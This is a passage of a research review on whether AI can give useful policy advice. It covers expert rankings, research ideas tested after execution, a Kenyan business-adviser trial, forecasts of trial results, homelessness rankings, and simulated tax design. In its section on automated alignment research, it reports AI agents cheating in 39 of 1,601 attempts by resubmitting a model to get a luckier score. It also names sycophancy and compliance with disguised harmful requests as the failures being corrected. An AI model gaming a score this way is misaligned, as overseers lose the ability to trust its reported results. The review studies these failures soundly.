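Research with officials is at an early stage. The Living Library describes an experiment in which two panels of retired senior public servants judged briefing notes written by people, by software, or by software with human editing. The experiment used older technology, and the panels judged whether the notes were useful, not whether a policy would work. *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* (de Silva, 2026) describes a planned trial in Sri Lanka, running until 2028, that will test whether an AI tool helps government officials use research evidence.

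### Three experts and ten papers on Chinese social security

One small study, *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?* (Ke, Zhou and Zhao, 2025), did ask specialists to judge actual policy recommendations. The researchers took ten papers from a Chinese journal of social security, removed the recommendations, and had two LLMs, GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, write new ones from the rest of each paper. Three experts then ranked the three sets for each paper without knowing who had written which. DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine of the ten papers, and the original authors for the other. GPT-4o came last for nine.

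Nine first places out of ten are unlikely to be luck, but three experts and one journal are a narrow basis for general claims about LLMs. The comparison may also have been unfair to the human authors. They had written in paragraphs and the models in bullet points, which would have revealed who wrote what, so the researchers used DeepSeek-R1 to condense the human recommendations into bullet points. Other experts checked that the meaning survived, but condensing can still remove the reasons and qualifications that made the original good.

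One of the papers, on social insurance for delivery riders, recommended placing low earners in the basic scheme for residents and steering others towards the scheme for employees, with flexible payments. DeepSeek-R1 was much more specific. It proposed cutting the income on which the lowest-paid riders' pension contributions are calculated to 40 to 50 per cent of the standard level, cited a German scheme for low-paid jobs, and set out a timetable in three phases. It also included a feasibility assessment, which the human authors had left out. According to this assessment, the costs would be controllable and there would be little resistance because the delivery companies could absorb some of the expense through economies of scale.

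Those statements concern support factors and how companies will react, and an overseer would want to know whether they are true. She can't learn this from the experts' ranking, because nobody carried out any of the recommendations. Ke and colleagues conclude that LLMs are weak at balancing competing interests and controlling fiscal risk. Each paper also gave the models a researcher's findings about the problem, an advantage that an official's chatbot may lack.

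### Research ideas before and after 100 hours of work

Experts can misjudge a proposal when they have only read it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured the size of this error for AI research ideas. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored ideas from an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, higher than ideas from human researchers. The new study recruited 43 researchers to carry out one idea each. Each researcher chose a topic and was then randomly assigned a human idea (19 researchers) or an LLM idea (24), without knowing which kind it was.

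They spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the method itself. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then reviewed the results. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
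| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Effectiveness is the measure closest to whether a policy will work. The LLM's ideas lost 1.9 points on it, while the human ideas lost less than 0.1. The LLM's ideas fell further than the human ones on all four measures, by more than chance can easily explain. Their final scores were also lower on every measure, but with only 43 projects that could be luck. So we can be fairly confident that the first reviewers overrated the LLM's ideas relative to the human ones, but less confident that the LLM's ideas were worse.

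Careless work doesn't obviously explain the drop. The researchers spent 19 fewer hours on average on the LLM's ideas, but reviewers gave both groups the same marks for code quality and nearly the same for following the original idea. Unrealistic plans explain a little of the drop. Six of the LLM's ideas called for people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the results. One reviewer had found this the exciting part. The researchers replaced these judges with automatic scoring to save time and money. But scores for the LLM's ideas still fell further when Si and colleagues left those six projects out.

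The main reason seems to be that reviewers of a written idea have to guess how it will turn out. One wrote of an LLM idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Once the experiments were finished, reviewers could see that a method barely beat a simpler one, used a lot of computing power, or had not been compared with a strong alternative. This explains how reviewers could overrate an idea, but they had to guess about the human ideas too, so it doesn't explain why they overrated the LLM's ideas more. Perhaps the human authors had learned from their own failed projects which attractive ideas tend not to work, and left those out.

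All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, which are far cheaper to test than a welfare reform, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model. More recent studies bear on the result without repeating the experiment:

- *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) had GPT-5 carry out other models' ideas automatically. Depending on the model and the task, between 42 and 78 per cent of the ideas could be run at all. The best of 50 ideas from one freely available model, Qwen3-235B, beat the standard method on both tasks.
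- *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared research proposals from six models with human papers. The proposals scored 11 points lower overall, and the gap was mainly in execution.
- *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compared AI-generated and human research in economics, a subject closer to policy. There the AI was weaker on both counts, but the gap was much larger in the quality of the ideas (2.2 standard deviations) than in execution (0.9).

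Newer models still produce weaker research than people in two of these three comparisons, though it isn't clear whether their ideas or their execution is the bigger problem. The Qwen result is compatible with their weaker performance, because the best of 50 ideas can be good even when the typical one is poor, as long as someone has the resources to try all 50.

### A business adviser in Kenya

A trial in Kenya came closer to policy advice, because people acted on the AI's suggestions and researchers measured the financial results. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 owners of small businesses, from fast-food shops to poultry farms. Owners chosen at random got unlimited use of a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. The researchers had given the model information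 about small Kenyan firms, so that it would suggest family loans or an informal cooperative, instead of venture capital, to an owner who needed money. For each question, the adviser gave three to five suggestions and explained how to carry them out.

Over the next two months, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenue and profit on average. The estimate was 0.05 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16. This rules out gains close to the roughly 0.5 SD that earlier studies found when AI helped people with well-defined work such as writing. The benefit could still be as large as that of ordinary business training, which is modest but worthwhile.

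The average combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses. Owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser. Owners above the median may have done over 15 per cent better, though this estimate is less certain and its margin of error just includes zero. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance, so the difference is less likely to be a fluke.

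In the 2024 draft, they thought the split arose because the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead finds that owners differed in which advice they put into practice. Neither their questions nor the advice they received seems to account for the split. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers by Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), adds that the weaker owners followed generic or misleading suggestions because they lacked the judgement to filter them out.

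The same advice can help one person and harm another. Suppose the adviser gives two shop owners the same four suggestions, of which one would raise profits, two would make no difference, and one would lose money. An owner who picks the profitable suggestion gains, while an owner who picks the one that loses money would have been better off with the business guide. An expert rating the list would give it the same mark in both cases.

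Poor judgement is a plausible reason for picking badly, but the trial can't establish it because owners chose for themselves which suggestions to follow. A struggling owner might recognise the best suggestion but lack the money to follow it. Money would then be the missing support factor, and better judgement would not help her much.

Ministries could face the same difficulty. The British officials who ask a model for a long list of options and then cut it down are choosing among suggestions, like the shop owners. A ministry has more people to check its choice than a poultry farmer does. But if the Kenyan pattern holds for ministries, AI advice will do the most harm in weak ones, which also have the most to gain from good advice.

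GPT-4 came out in 2023, and a current model might well give fewer bad suggestions. That would probably help the weaker owners most, since they were the ones who acted on the bad suggestions. No close repeat of the experiment has results yet. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* describes a similar trial with entrepreneurs in Kampala but gives no findings. A newer experiment with 515 start-ups, *Mapping AI into Production*, found that firms discovered 44 per cent more uses for AI after learning how other firms had reorganised around it, but it tested the effect of information about AI, not advice from an AI.

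### Where AI methods beat experts' ideas

AI proposals have also beaten experts' proposals on measured results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistakes, stating known falsehoods under pressure, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Public tests exist for all ten.

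The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each one read the research literature, wrote up a method, and trained the small model with it for about half an hour. A separate program then returned a score. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours and could see one another's methods and results.

For comparison, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to come up with an idea for the same tests. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten problems. They produced 30 ideas, which covered seven of the problems. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do this. The AI's methods also improved the models' behaviour on a test the agents had never seen, and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

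The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers had one attempt and never saw a score. The AI's result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the top score among many is partly luck. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with some random error, the highest score would on average exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations of that error. The unseen test guards well against mistaking luck for improvement, but it compared the AI's methods with the untrained model, not with the human ideas.

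### How much fast feedback explains

Quick, measurable feedback probably explains much of the difference between this success and the earlier disappointments. The agents could find out within hours that a method had failed, and try another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not revise its research ideas this way, because each went to a person who was not allowed to change the method, and the model never saw the results. The Kenyan owners could return to their adviser as often as they liked, but they could not tell from a bad week's takings which suggestion was to blame.

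Some evidence for this comes from the agents' own work. Their scores rose steadily as they tried more methods. The researchers also compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. Both sets did about equally well, which suggests that the quality of the first idea wasn't what mattered most. In another comparison, on agreeing with users' mistakes, agents that could see one another's results closed 23 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while agents that couldn't closed 17 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference is only suggestive.

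The studies also differed in ways other than feedback. Claude Opus 4.8 is a much stronger model than GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agents carried out their own methods, so no separate implementer could misunderstand or resist them. Chen and colleagues reported the best method found, while Si and colleagues reported the average idea. A clean test would give Opus 4.8 a single attempt or give the 28 researchers 150 attempts.

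Feedback of this kind can also make up for missing local knowledge. The agents tested each method on the model they were trying to fix, so a method that depended on something the model lacked got a low score, and the agents moved on without anyone having to know what was missing. An official who only reads a proposal has to work out the support factors herself. If she can test it cheaply in her own schools or offices, she will see the effect of a missing support factor even if she can't name it.

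Few policies allow that many tests. A tutoring contract may produce reading scores only once or twice a year, and no country can try 150 anti-corruption agencies. Reminder letters are an exception, because an office can see within weeks whether people paid. But the American nudge units tested a typical nudge on about 10,000 people, and at that rate 150 versions would need 1.5 million recipients. A national tax authority could send that many letters, but most cities could not.

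Even an agency with fast feedback would need to choose its measures carefully. When Chen and colleagues had the agents work towards one test instead of several, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. They also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. An AI that adjusted a reading programme to raise marks on a single test could do so without improving pupils' reading.

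Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on problems that take days to show up, because each attempt takes longer. Most social policies take years to show results. An AI that advises on them can't learn by trial and error, so the quality of its advice depends on how well it predicts those results.

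## Tests of whether AI can predict a policy's effects

Language models have become good at predicting a trial's results from the plan its researchers wrote beforehand, a task closely related to predicting a policy's effects. The best evidence comes from the economist Eva Vivalt, whose 2020 collection of development studies had shown how badly one trial can predict another. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested recent models on results that became public only after the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations (SD), compared with 0.082 SD when the average effect from the other papers in the test was used as the forecast.

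### Forecasting trials from their plans

Economists who run trials often post a plan in a public registry before they have results, describing the treatment, participants, outcomes and intended analysis. Vivalt found 39 papers whose findings first appeared in 2026 and whose plans were detailed enough to forecast from. Their topics include AI tutoring in Sierra Leone, online buddies for job seekers in the Netherlands, savings and health in Kenya, and how American nursing homes choose whom to admit. All but two used random assignment. The other two are about policies already in force, namely school phone bans and rules against buying sugary drinks with food benefits.

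Claude Opus 5 turned each plan into specific questions, such as how many percentage points a pricing scheme would add to the chance that a visitor bought something. GPT-6 Astra checked the questions. Neither model had the finished papers at this stage. The forecasting models, which had no web access, then received the plan and the questions and gave an expected effect and a range for each question. Vivalt converted the answers to standard deviations to compare them across studies.

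The plans produced 14,103 questions, but most did not clearly match any number in the finished papers. After further checks, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained. The reviewers who decided whether a question matched a result did not see the forecasts, so they could not favour questions that a model had got right.

Each model answered questions only from papers that came out after its own training cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, whose cutoff was the end of April 2026, that left 862 questions from 21 papers.

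A model could still do well if its training data included a result that had leaked early, perhaps in a conference abstract or a newspaper interview. Vivalt searched for such leaks and dropped every paper that had one. She also asked the models to flag any result they recognised. They flagged none from the 39 papers, though they did flag some from papers she had already dropped. GPT-5.1 provides another check because its knowledge cutoff is September 2024, long before any of these papers appeared. It also beat the simple benchmarks, though by less than the newer models did.

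### How accurate the forecasts were

The table compares GPT-6 Astra with two simpler ways of predicting. The first two columns are in standard deviations. The last column is the average of the squared errors, so a few large misses can raise it a lot.

| Method | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers in the test | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |
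| Average of other trials of the same programme (older studies) | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |

Always predicting zero gave a mean squared error of 0.040, nearly twice Astra's.

Some of Astra's error was unavoidable because each trial's estimate contains noise. Vivalt could subtract this noise for 538 of the questions. On those, Astra's mean squared error was 0.015, less than half the 0.032 from using the other papers' average as the prediction.

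That average is easy to beat because it gives nearly the same prediction for a phone ban as for a tutoring programme. A sensible official would average earlier trials of the policy she is considering. The last row of the table approximates this with Vivalt's 2020 collection, predicting each study from the others on the same programme and outcome. The older studies reported larger effects, which makes larger errors likely. Once Vivalt rescaled them to match the new papers, the mean squared error fell from 0.095 to 0.035. Astra's 0.021 is still lower, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which Vivalt could test on 32 papers, had a clearer lead over the rescaled figure.

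The models also had the new study's plan, which describes the place, the participants and often who will run the programme, while the average of other trials includes nothing about the new study. Some of the models' advantage may come from having the plan rather than from good judgement about it. Vivalt did not test how well economists forecast from the same plans, which would be a useful comparison.

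A forecast with an error of 0.053 SD is accurate enough to be useful. If a tutoring programme will raise scores by 0.15 SD, a forecast of 0.10 or 0.20 would probably lead to the same decision. The average error of 0.098 SD is more worrying, since it could make a worthwhile programme seem to do almost nothing.

### When the models were uncertain

Each model also gave a range that should contain the reported effect 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the range did so between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1 was overconfident, with ranges that contained the effect only 65 per cent of the time. Ranges tended to be wider for predictions with larger errors, so an official could treat a wide range as a sign that the prediction may be further off.

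Astra's forecasts were a little too spread out. A difference of 0.10 SD between two forecasts corresponded to a difference of about 0.086 SD between the reported effects. Someone who picks the policy with the highest forecast should therefore expect a slightly smaller effect than Astra forecast.

A few papers account for much of the total error. Leaving out any one of them changes Astra's mean squared error only slightly, to between 0.018 and 0.022, so the result doesn't depend on a single paper. But an official can't be sure whether Astra's prediction for her own policy will be far off.

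The models did more than guess small numbers. The four papers that came out in January 2026 reported unusually large effects, and Vivalt's averages imply that predicting zero for them would have given a mean squared error of about 0.34, compared with about 0.04 for GPT-5.1. This small sample suggests that a model can recognise at least some programmes that will have large effects.

### Which studies the test left out

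About one question in ten passed Vivalt's checks. She excluded a question if the researchers never reported its outcome, or reported it in a form she could not match or standardise. The excluded questions may come disproportionately from studies that went badly wrong, because a team whose programme collapsed halfway has less to report. No Lean Season's partner lost its contract before the results of the last trial were in, which a forecast of the programme's effect on migration would not have covered.

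Vivalt also chose studies with detailed plans, and those may be the easiest to forecast. Within her sample, forecasts tended to be better for studies with longer plans, although the pattern varied between models and registries. She suggests that researchers could get better forecasts by writing fuller descriptions. She may be right, but studies with long plans might also be more predictable for other reasons, such as testing familiar treatments.

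Some plans included results from a small pilot. The plan for the nursing-home study gave racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points from an earlier round. That study and one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil, whose plan also contained pilot findings, supplied more than two-thirds of Astra's questions. Vivalt gave every paper equal weight in the mean squared error, so these two did not dominate it. Without the papers that had pilot findings, Astra's mean squared error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the other papers' average.

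Most policy proposals are much less detailed than a trial plan. A ministry's proposal may include a budget and a timetable but omit who will train the staff or how many people are likely to take part. Vivalt's results show how well a model can predict effects when researchers have already worked out those details.

### Surveys and field experiments

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested a much older model, GPT-4, on a narrower kind of study. It covered 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. In a typical experiment, some people read a message and others don't, and then everyone answers the same questions. The researchers gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary participant, the message and the questions, and asked how that person would respond. They repeated this for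 a representative mix of imaginary Americans and compared the average answers with and without the message.

GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as a group of people's pooled forecasts did. The correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public by the model's training cutoff, so memorization can't explain it. Models that anyone can download also did well.

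GPT-4 was much worse at predicting the size of the effects. In a commentary on the study, the economist Steve Bickley says that GPT-4's estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Estimates can be this far off and still correlate strongly with them. If three messages change opinion by 2, 4 and 6 points, forecasts of 4, 8 and 12 correlate perfectly with the real changes, even though each is twice as large. Such forecasts would help a health department choose the best of three leaflets but mislead it about whether any leaflet is worth printing. Halving them would help, as long as the model exaggerates the leaflets' effects by the same factor as in the study.

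Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested the model on 15 megastudies, which are large experiments that compare many treatments at once. Some measured behaviour, such as gym visits, rather than survey answers. The correlations were lower for the megastudies but comparable to those of pooled experts, so the weaker results may be due more to the difficulty of the task than to a weakness of the model. Bickley adds that combining the model's forecasts with people's was more accurate than using either alone.

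*The AI interviewer* cites an older test in which a model predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78 per cent accuracy. *Simulating Public Opinion* appears to describe a version of the same test with 319 experiments, and reports that GPT-4 did worse on studies about gender and on those outside the West. The experiments were published, so GPT-4 may have seen some of the results, and it only had to choose among possible outcomes, not estimate the size of an effect. An accuracy figure averaged over mostly Western studies may also be too optimistic for an official in Dhaka or Nairobi.

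In a survey experiment, the message is the whole treatment, and researchers can deliver it perfectly to everyone. Delivery doesn't depend on teachers turning up or a ministry paying them on time, as it might in a real education policy. If a model accurately predicts reactions to a message, that is evidence that it can judge one step of a policy's mechanism, such as whether a reminder will persuade people to book a clinic appointment, but the policy can still fail if the clinic has no appointments available.

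### Policies with surprising effects

A model might predict ordinary results well but fail when a policy does the opposite of what people expect. For example, when a group of Israeli daycare centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, perhaps because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for rather than as breaking an obligation.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested four models on 40 policies with published effects, including this one. Each policy was labelled obvious, ambiguous or counter-intuitive. Every model answered each question ten times under each of five sets of instructions, for 8,000 answers.

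For 14 of the policies, the models answered yes or no to a statement about the effect. They were right 98.7 per cent of the time, but the correct answer was "no" in all 14 cases, so always answering "no" would have scored 100 per cent. In the other 26 cases, which are more informative, the models had to say whether an outcome would have gone up, gone down or stayed much the same without the policy. They were right 69.3 per cent of the time.

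The paper's main claim is that step-by-step reasoning helps less when the true finding is counter-intuitive. Asking the models to reason this way raised their accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on obvious cases and by 13.8 points on counter-intuitive ones. Yet across all five sets of instructions, accuracy was almost the same on obvious cases (68.2 per cent) as on counter-intuitive ones (69 per cent).

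The next table helps explain how both can be true. It shows the percentage of correct answers on the 26 harder cases. The last column, calculated from the paper's averages, combines obvious and ambiguous cases.

| Instruction to the model | 8 counter-intuitive cases | 18 other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a plain question | 70 | 73 |
| Answer as an experienced econometrician | 65 | 48 |
| Think step by step | 84 | 97 |
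| Fill in a template of causes and other explanations | 85 | 98 |
| Respond to analysts who think the policy had no effect | 42 | 31 |

With step-by-step reasoning, the models did worse on the counter-intuitive cases. The econometrician role and the sceptical analysts lowered scores more on the other cases, which brought the averages level. An official who wants good advice would ask for reasoning, so the third and fourth rows are the most relevant to her. They show a weakness, but a 13-point gap across eight cases amounts to about one case. The cases on daycare fines and on American laws that let people carry concealed guns were especially hard. Researchers still dispute He's answer for the gun laws, which is that they increase violent crime.

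The models also differed greatly in accuracy. GPT-5.2 was right in 96.3 per cent of cases overall, and it did as well on the harder counter-intuitive cases (94.5 per cent) as on the harder cases generally (94.3 per cent). GPT-4.1 was right on only 43.2 per cent of the counter-intuitive ones, where guessing would get 33 per cent right. Stronger models may therefore no longer have much general difficulty with surprising findings.

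None of this shows that GPT-5.2 can predict a surprising result in advance. The policies had to be prominent, so the studies were probably in the models' training data. He argues that the models were not simply recalling the studies, because they were not more accurate on the more heavily cited ones. But all of the studies were well known, so even the less cited ones could have appeared many times in the training data. The questions were also about what would have happened without the policy, so a model trained on the finding that fines increased lateness had to answer "decrease". Some wrong answers may therefore come from mistakes in reversing the finding.

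Three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine answered the same 40 questions, and each got 25 or 26 right. Most of the models did better, though people who had read the studies would have too.

### Local judgements about homelessness

Forecasting tests compare predictions with what happened, while two projects on homelessness compare models' choices with those of people who know the local area.

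In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) created 40 dilemmas for each of four cities (Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana) and ten that were not about any particular city. Each dilemma described a problem facing a charity, such as how to divide emergency housing funds, and offered four policies. The researchers and local specialists wrote one Barcelona dilemma as a model. GPT-4.1 wrote the rest, following instructions to think like a local expert, and people then reviewed them.

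Six models ranked the four policies. Most pairs of models picked the same favourite 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They agreed less on the full order. The correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.31 to 0.65, meaning that two models typically ordered one or two of the six pairs of policies differently. The models' written justifications were very similar, so an official who asked two models for advice could get much the same reasoning for different priorities.

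Two experts from each city except Macau ranked the policies in ten local dilemmas and the ten general ones. Le Coz and colleagues report that the models' recommendations varied compared with the experts', but they still see potential in the models if people with local knowledge check and adapt the advice.

Disagreement with a local expert is a reason to look more closely at a recommendation, but it doesn't show that the recommendation would fail. The researchers told the experts that there was no single correct answer, and the experts' rankings reflected their ethical priorities as well as their knowledge of the city. The dilemmas also contained only what GPT-4.1 and the reviewers thought to include. If a shelter in Johannesburg is half empty for a reason nobody has written down, the dilemmas would probably omit that reason.

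*Street-Level AI* used real records from St. Louis, where caseworkers decide who gets scarce housing support. To keep the records confidential, the researchers could only use models that ran on their own computers, and they chose two small ones with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of households, and a program combined the answers into a ranking.

The correlations between these rankings and the official vulnerability scores were all between −0.20 and 0.22. The rankings were also unstable. When a model ranked the same households twice, the correlation between its two lists was between 0.03 and 0.48. Frontier models seem far more consistent when forecasting. When Vivalt repeated the same requests, the new answers had an average correlation of 0.97 with the old ones. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the instability in St. Louis may not be typical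 of current models.

The researchers then compared the rankings with who received intensive help. One measure is how often a household that got help ranks above one that didn't, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. For single adults, the figure was 69 per cent for the official score, about 62 for one model and about 52 for the other. For families and young people, the figures for the models and the official scores were all between 51 and 57 per cent.

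The models did not match the caseworkers, but neither did the city's own scores in most groups. Caseworkers could give a household only what was available that week, which none of the rankings took into account. The models' instructions also left out the official scoring rules. An experienced social worker from another country might also have ranked the households differently.

A follow-up study, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), tested three small models. It looked for contradictions in which a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A, and checked how much the final ranking changed between runs. Qwen gave the most stable rankings on all four datasets, three on homelessness and one from emergency departments, but contradicted itself the most on three of them. Llama contradicted itself the least but gave less stable rankings. An official who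 gets the same list from a model five times may therefore still have a list based on incoherent judgements, and even a stable, coherent model could be consistently wrong.

### Predicting a trial and predicting a transfer

The St. Louis models had local records but no measure of whether help would work. Vivalt's models predicted whether treatments worked, but from plans by researchers who had already chosen a site, found a partner and arranged the staff. An official with a result from one place needs both local information and predicted effects to predict what will happen when her own organisation runs the programme.

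A model could do well at Vivalt's task without predicting how a policy's effect depends on who runs it. In the Kenyan contract teacher study, World Vision's teachers raised scores by 0.18 SD and the government's by 0.02, on the researchers' preferred figures. A model that forecast 0.10 for both would be off by 0.08 SD each time, which is less than Astra's average error. It would do well by Vivalt's measure but miss the whole difference between the charity and the ministry, which was what the ministry most needed to know.

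Vivalt did not compare forecasts for the same programme under different implementers. Ashokkumar and colleagues' survey experiments hardly involve an implementer, and each of He's cases concerns a policy in the place that adopted it. Their results therefore do not show how well a model can predict a policy's effects when it moves to a new implementer or place.

A direct test could follow the design of the Kenyan trial:

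1. Find trials in which two organisations, such as a charity and a ministry, will run the same programme in randomly chosen places. The results must come out after the model's training cutoff, which rules out the Kenyan trial itself.
2. Give the model what an official would have: the report of the original trial, and a description of each organisation that covers its staff, its supervision and whether it pays people on time.
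3. Ask for the effect under each organisation and for the difference between them.
4. Compare the predicted difference with simple rules, such as "no difference" or "the ministry gets half the effect", and with forecasts from people who know the organisations.
5. Repeat the exercise without the descriptions, to see whether the model makes good use of local facts when it has them.

The main score should measure how well a model predicts the difference between the two organisations. A model could earn a good average score by always predicting a small effect, because most programmes have small effects.

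Such a test would need many trials. Suppose the true differences between implementers vary around their average by about 0.10 SD, and each trial measures its difference with a typical error of 0.10 SD. Even if a model predicted every true difference exactly, it would take about 24 trials for its advantage over always guessing the average to reach twice the standard error. That is slightly more than the 21 papers Vivalt used to test Astra, and few trials compare two implementers.

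Researchers could get more cases by pairing an original trial with a later one by a different organisation. Only the later result would have to be new to the model. But the second trial usually differs in its pupils, location and year as well as in who runs it, so a correct forecast would not show that the model had judged the implementer correctly. This might not matter much to the official, since all of those things will be different in her case too.

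Researchers could run a quicker check, without new trials, by replacing the charity's name with the ministry's in a plan and seeing whether the forecast changes. If it stays the same, the model probably does not account for who runs the programme. If it falls, the model may have learned that government programmes tend to have smaller effects, but researchers would need real results to tell whether the drop was the right size for that ministry.

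## Policies designed in simulations and laboratory games

The AI agents that beat human researchers at correcting small language models had about 150 scored attempts at each problem. A tax authority can't try 150 tax systems on its citizens, but it can try them on simulated ones. Several research teams have built a simulation, let an AI system test policies in it, and kept the policy that scored best. Such a policy comes with a measured result, which most written recommendations lack, but that result helps a real government only if real people respond to the policy as the simulated people did.

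### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known early example, a tax-setting system built with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a score, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well.

The model world is a small grid with four or ten simulated workers. Its rules are simple:

- Workers collect wood and stone, which they can sell to one another.
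- A worker can turn one unit of wood and one of stone into a house, and earns 10 to 30 coins for it, depending on its skill.
- Every action costs effort. A worker's score rises with its coins after tax and falls with its effort.
- Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner program sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end, the simulation collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers.

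Training is unstable because the workers learn to adapt to the taxes while the planner learns to adapt the taxes to the workers' behavior. The researchers therefore exposed the workers to random taxes first and let the planner start learning later.

The planner tried to maximise either a weighted average of the workers' scores that favoured the poor, or equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income, and equality runs from 0 (one worker has everything) to 1 (all have the same). On the second measure, an economy without taxes that produced 1,000 coins with an equality of 0.5 would score 500. A tax that cut production to 800 coins but raised equality to 0.7 would increase the score by 12 per cent, to 560.

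The main comparison was with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simpler economy, where each worker decides only once how much to work, the formula is known to be right, and the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes. In the grid world with four workers, the planner scored 8 per cent higher than the formula on the weighted average and 12 per cent higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers, it scored 2 per cent and 8.6 per cent higher on the same measures.

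The formula did worse partly because it assumes that workers respond to taxes independently. In the grid world, a higher tax on large incomes led the most skilled builder to buy less wood and stone. This lowered prices and reduced the incomes of the poorest workers, who earned far too little to be in that tax bracket. High earners also learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others.

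In an earlier paper also titled *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) tested a tax schedule from their simulations on people, who played for money in groups of four. In the simulations, the planner's taxes had beaten the formula by 16 per cent on equality multiplied by productivity. With people, a fixed schedule based on those taxes only matched the formula on this measure, though it did better on a measure that favoured poorer players. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the researchers switched trading off for people when they couldn't find a usable way for them to trade. People also blocked one another's access to materials, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

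Zheng and colleagues warn against using these taxes in the real world, since their simulation has few workers and is not grounded in real data. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, a 2021 follow-up on pandemic policy, likewise declines to endorse its learned policies for actual policymaking. The high tax rates are also a political obstacle. *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review of the field by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, notes that the original planner's rates exceeded 50 per cent at every income and reached 80 per cent for people on lower incomes.

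### Democratic AI

Zheng and colleagues had to choose the planner's goal themselves. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) instead trained a system to find a rule that people would vote for.

The participants played an investment game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins. Each player privately decided how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule then divided it among the players.

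The researchers compared the AI's rule with three others. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and puts in 5, while the other three players have 2 each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the three comparison rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Rich player gets back | Each other player gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Pay by coins (in proportion to coins contributed) | 8.0 | 3.2 |
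| Pay by share (in proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under an equal split, a player who puts in one more coin gets back only 0.4 coins, and contributions dwindled. Paying by coins solves that problem but preserves the inequality. Paying by share helps the poorer players, but the rich player in this example loses half of what she put in and has little reason to keep contributing.

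The AI system learned its own rule in four steps:

1. The researchers recorded how people played under various rules.
2. They trained neural networks to imitate those players, and predicted the imitation players' votes from how much each received relative to its starting coins.
3. Reinforcement learning searched for the rule that won the most simulated votes.
4. New participants played under that rule and a rival, then voted. The researchers added the new data and repeated the process.

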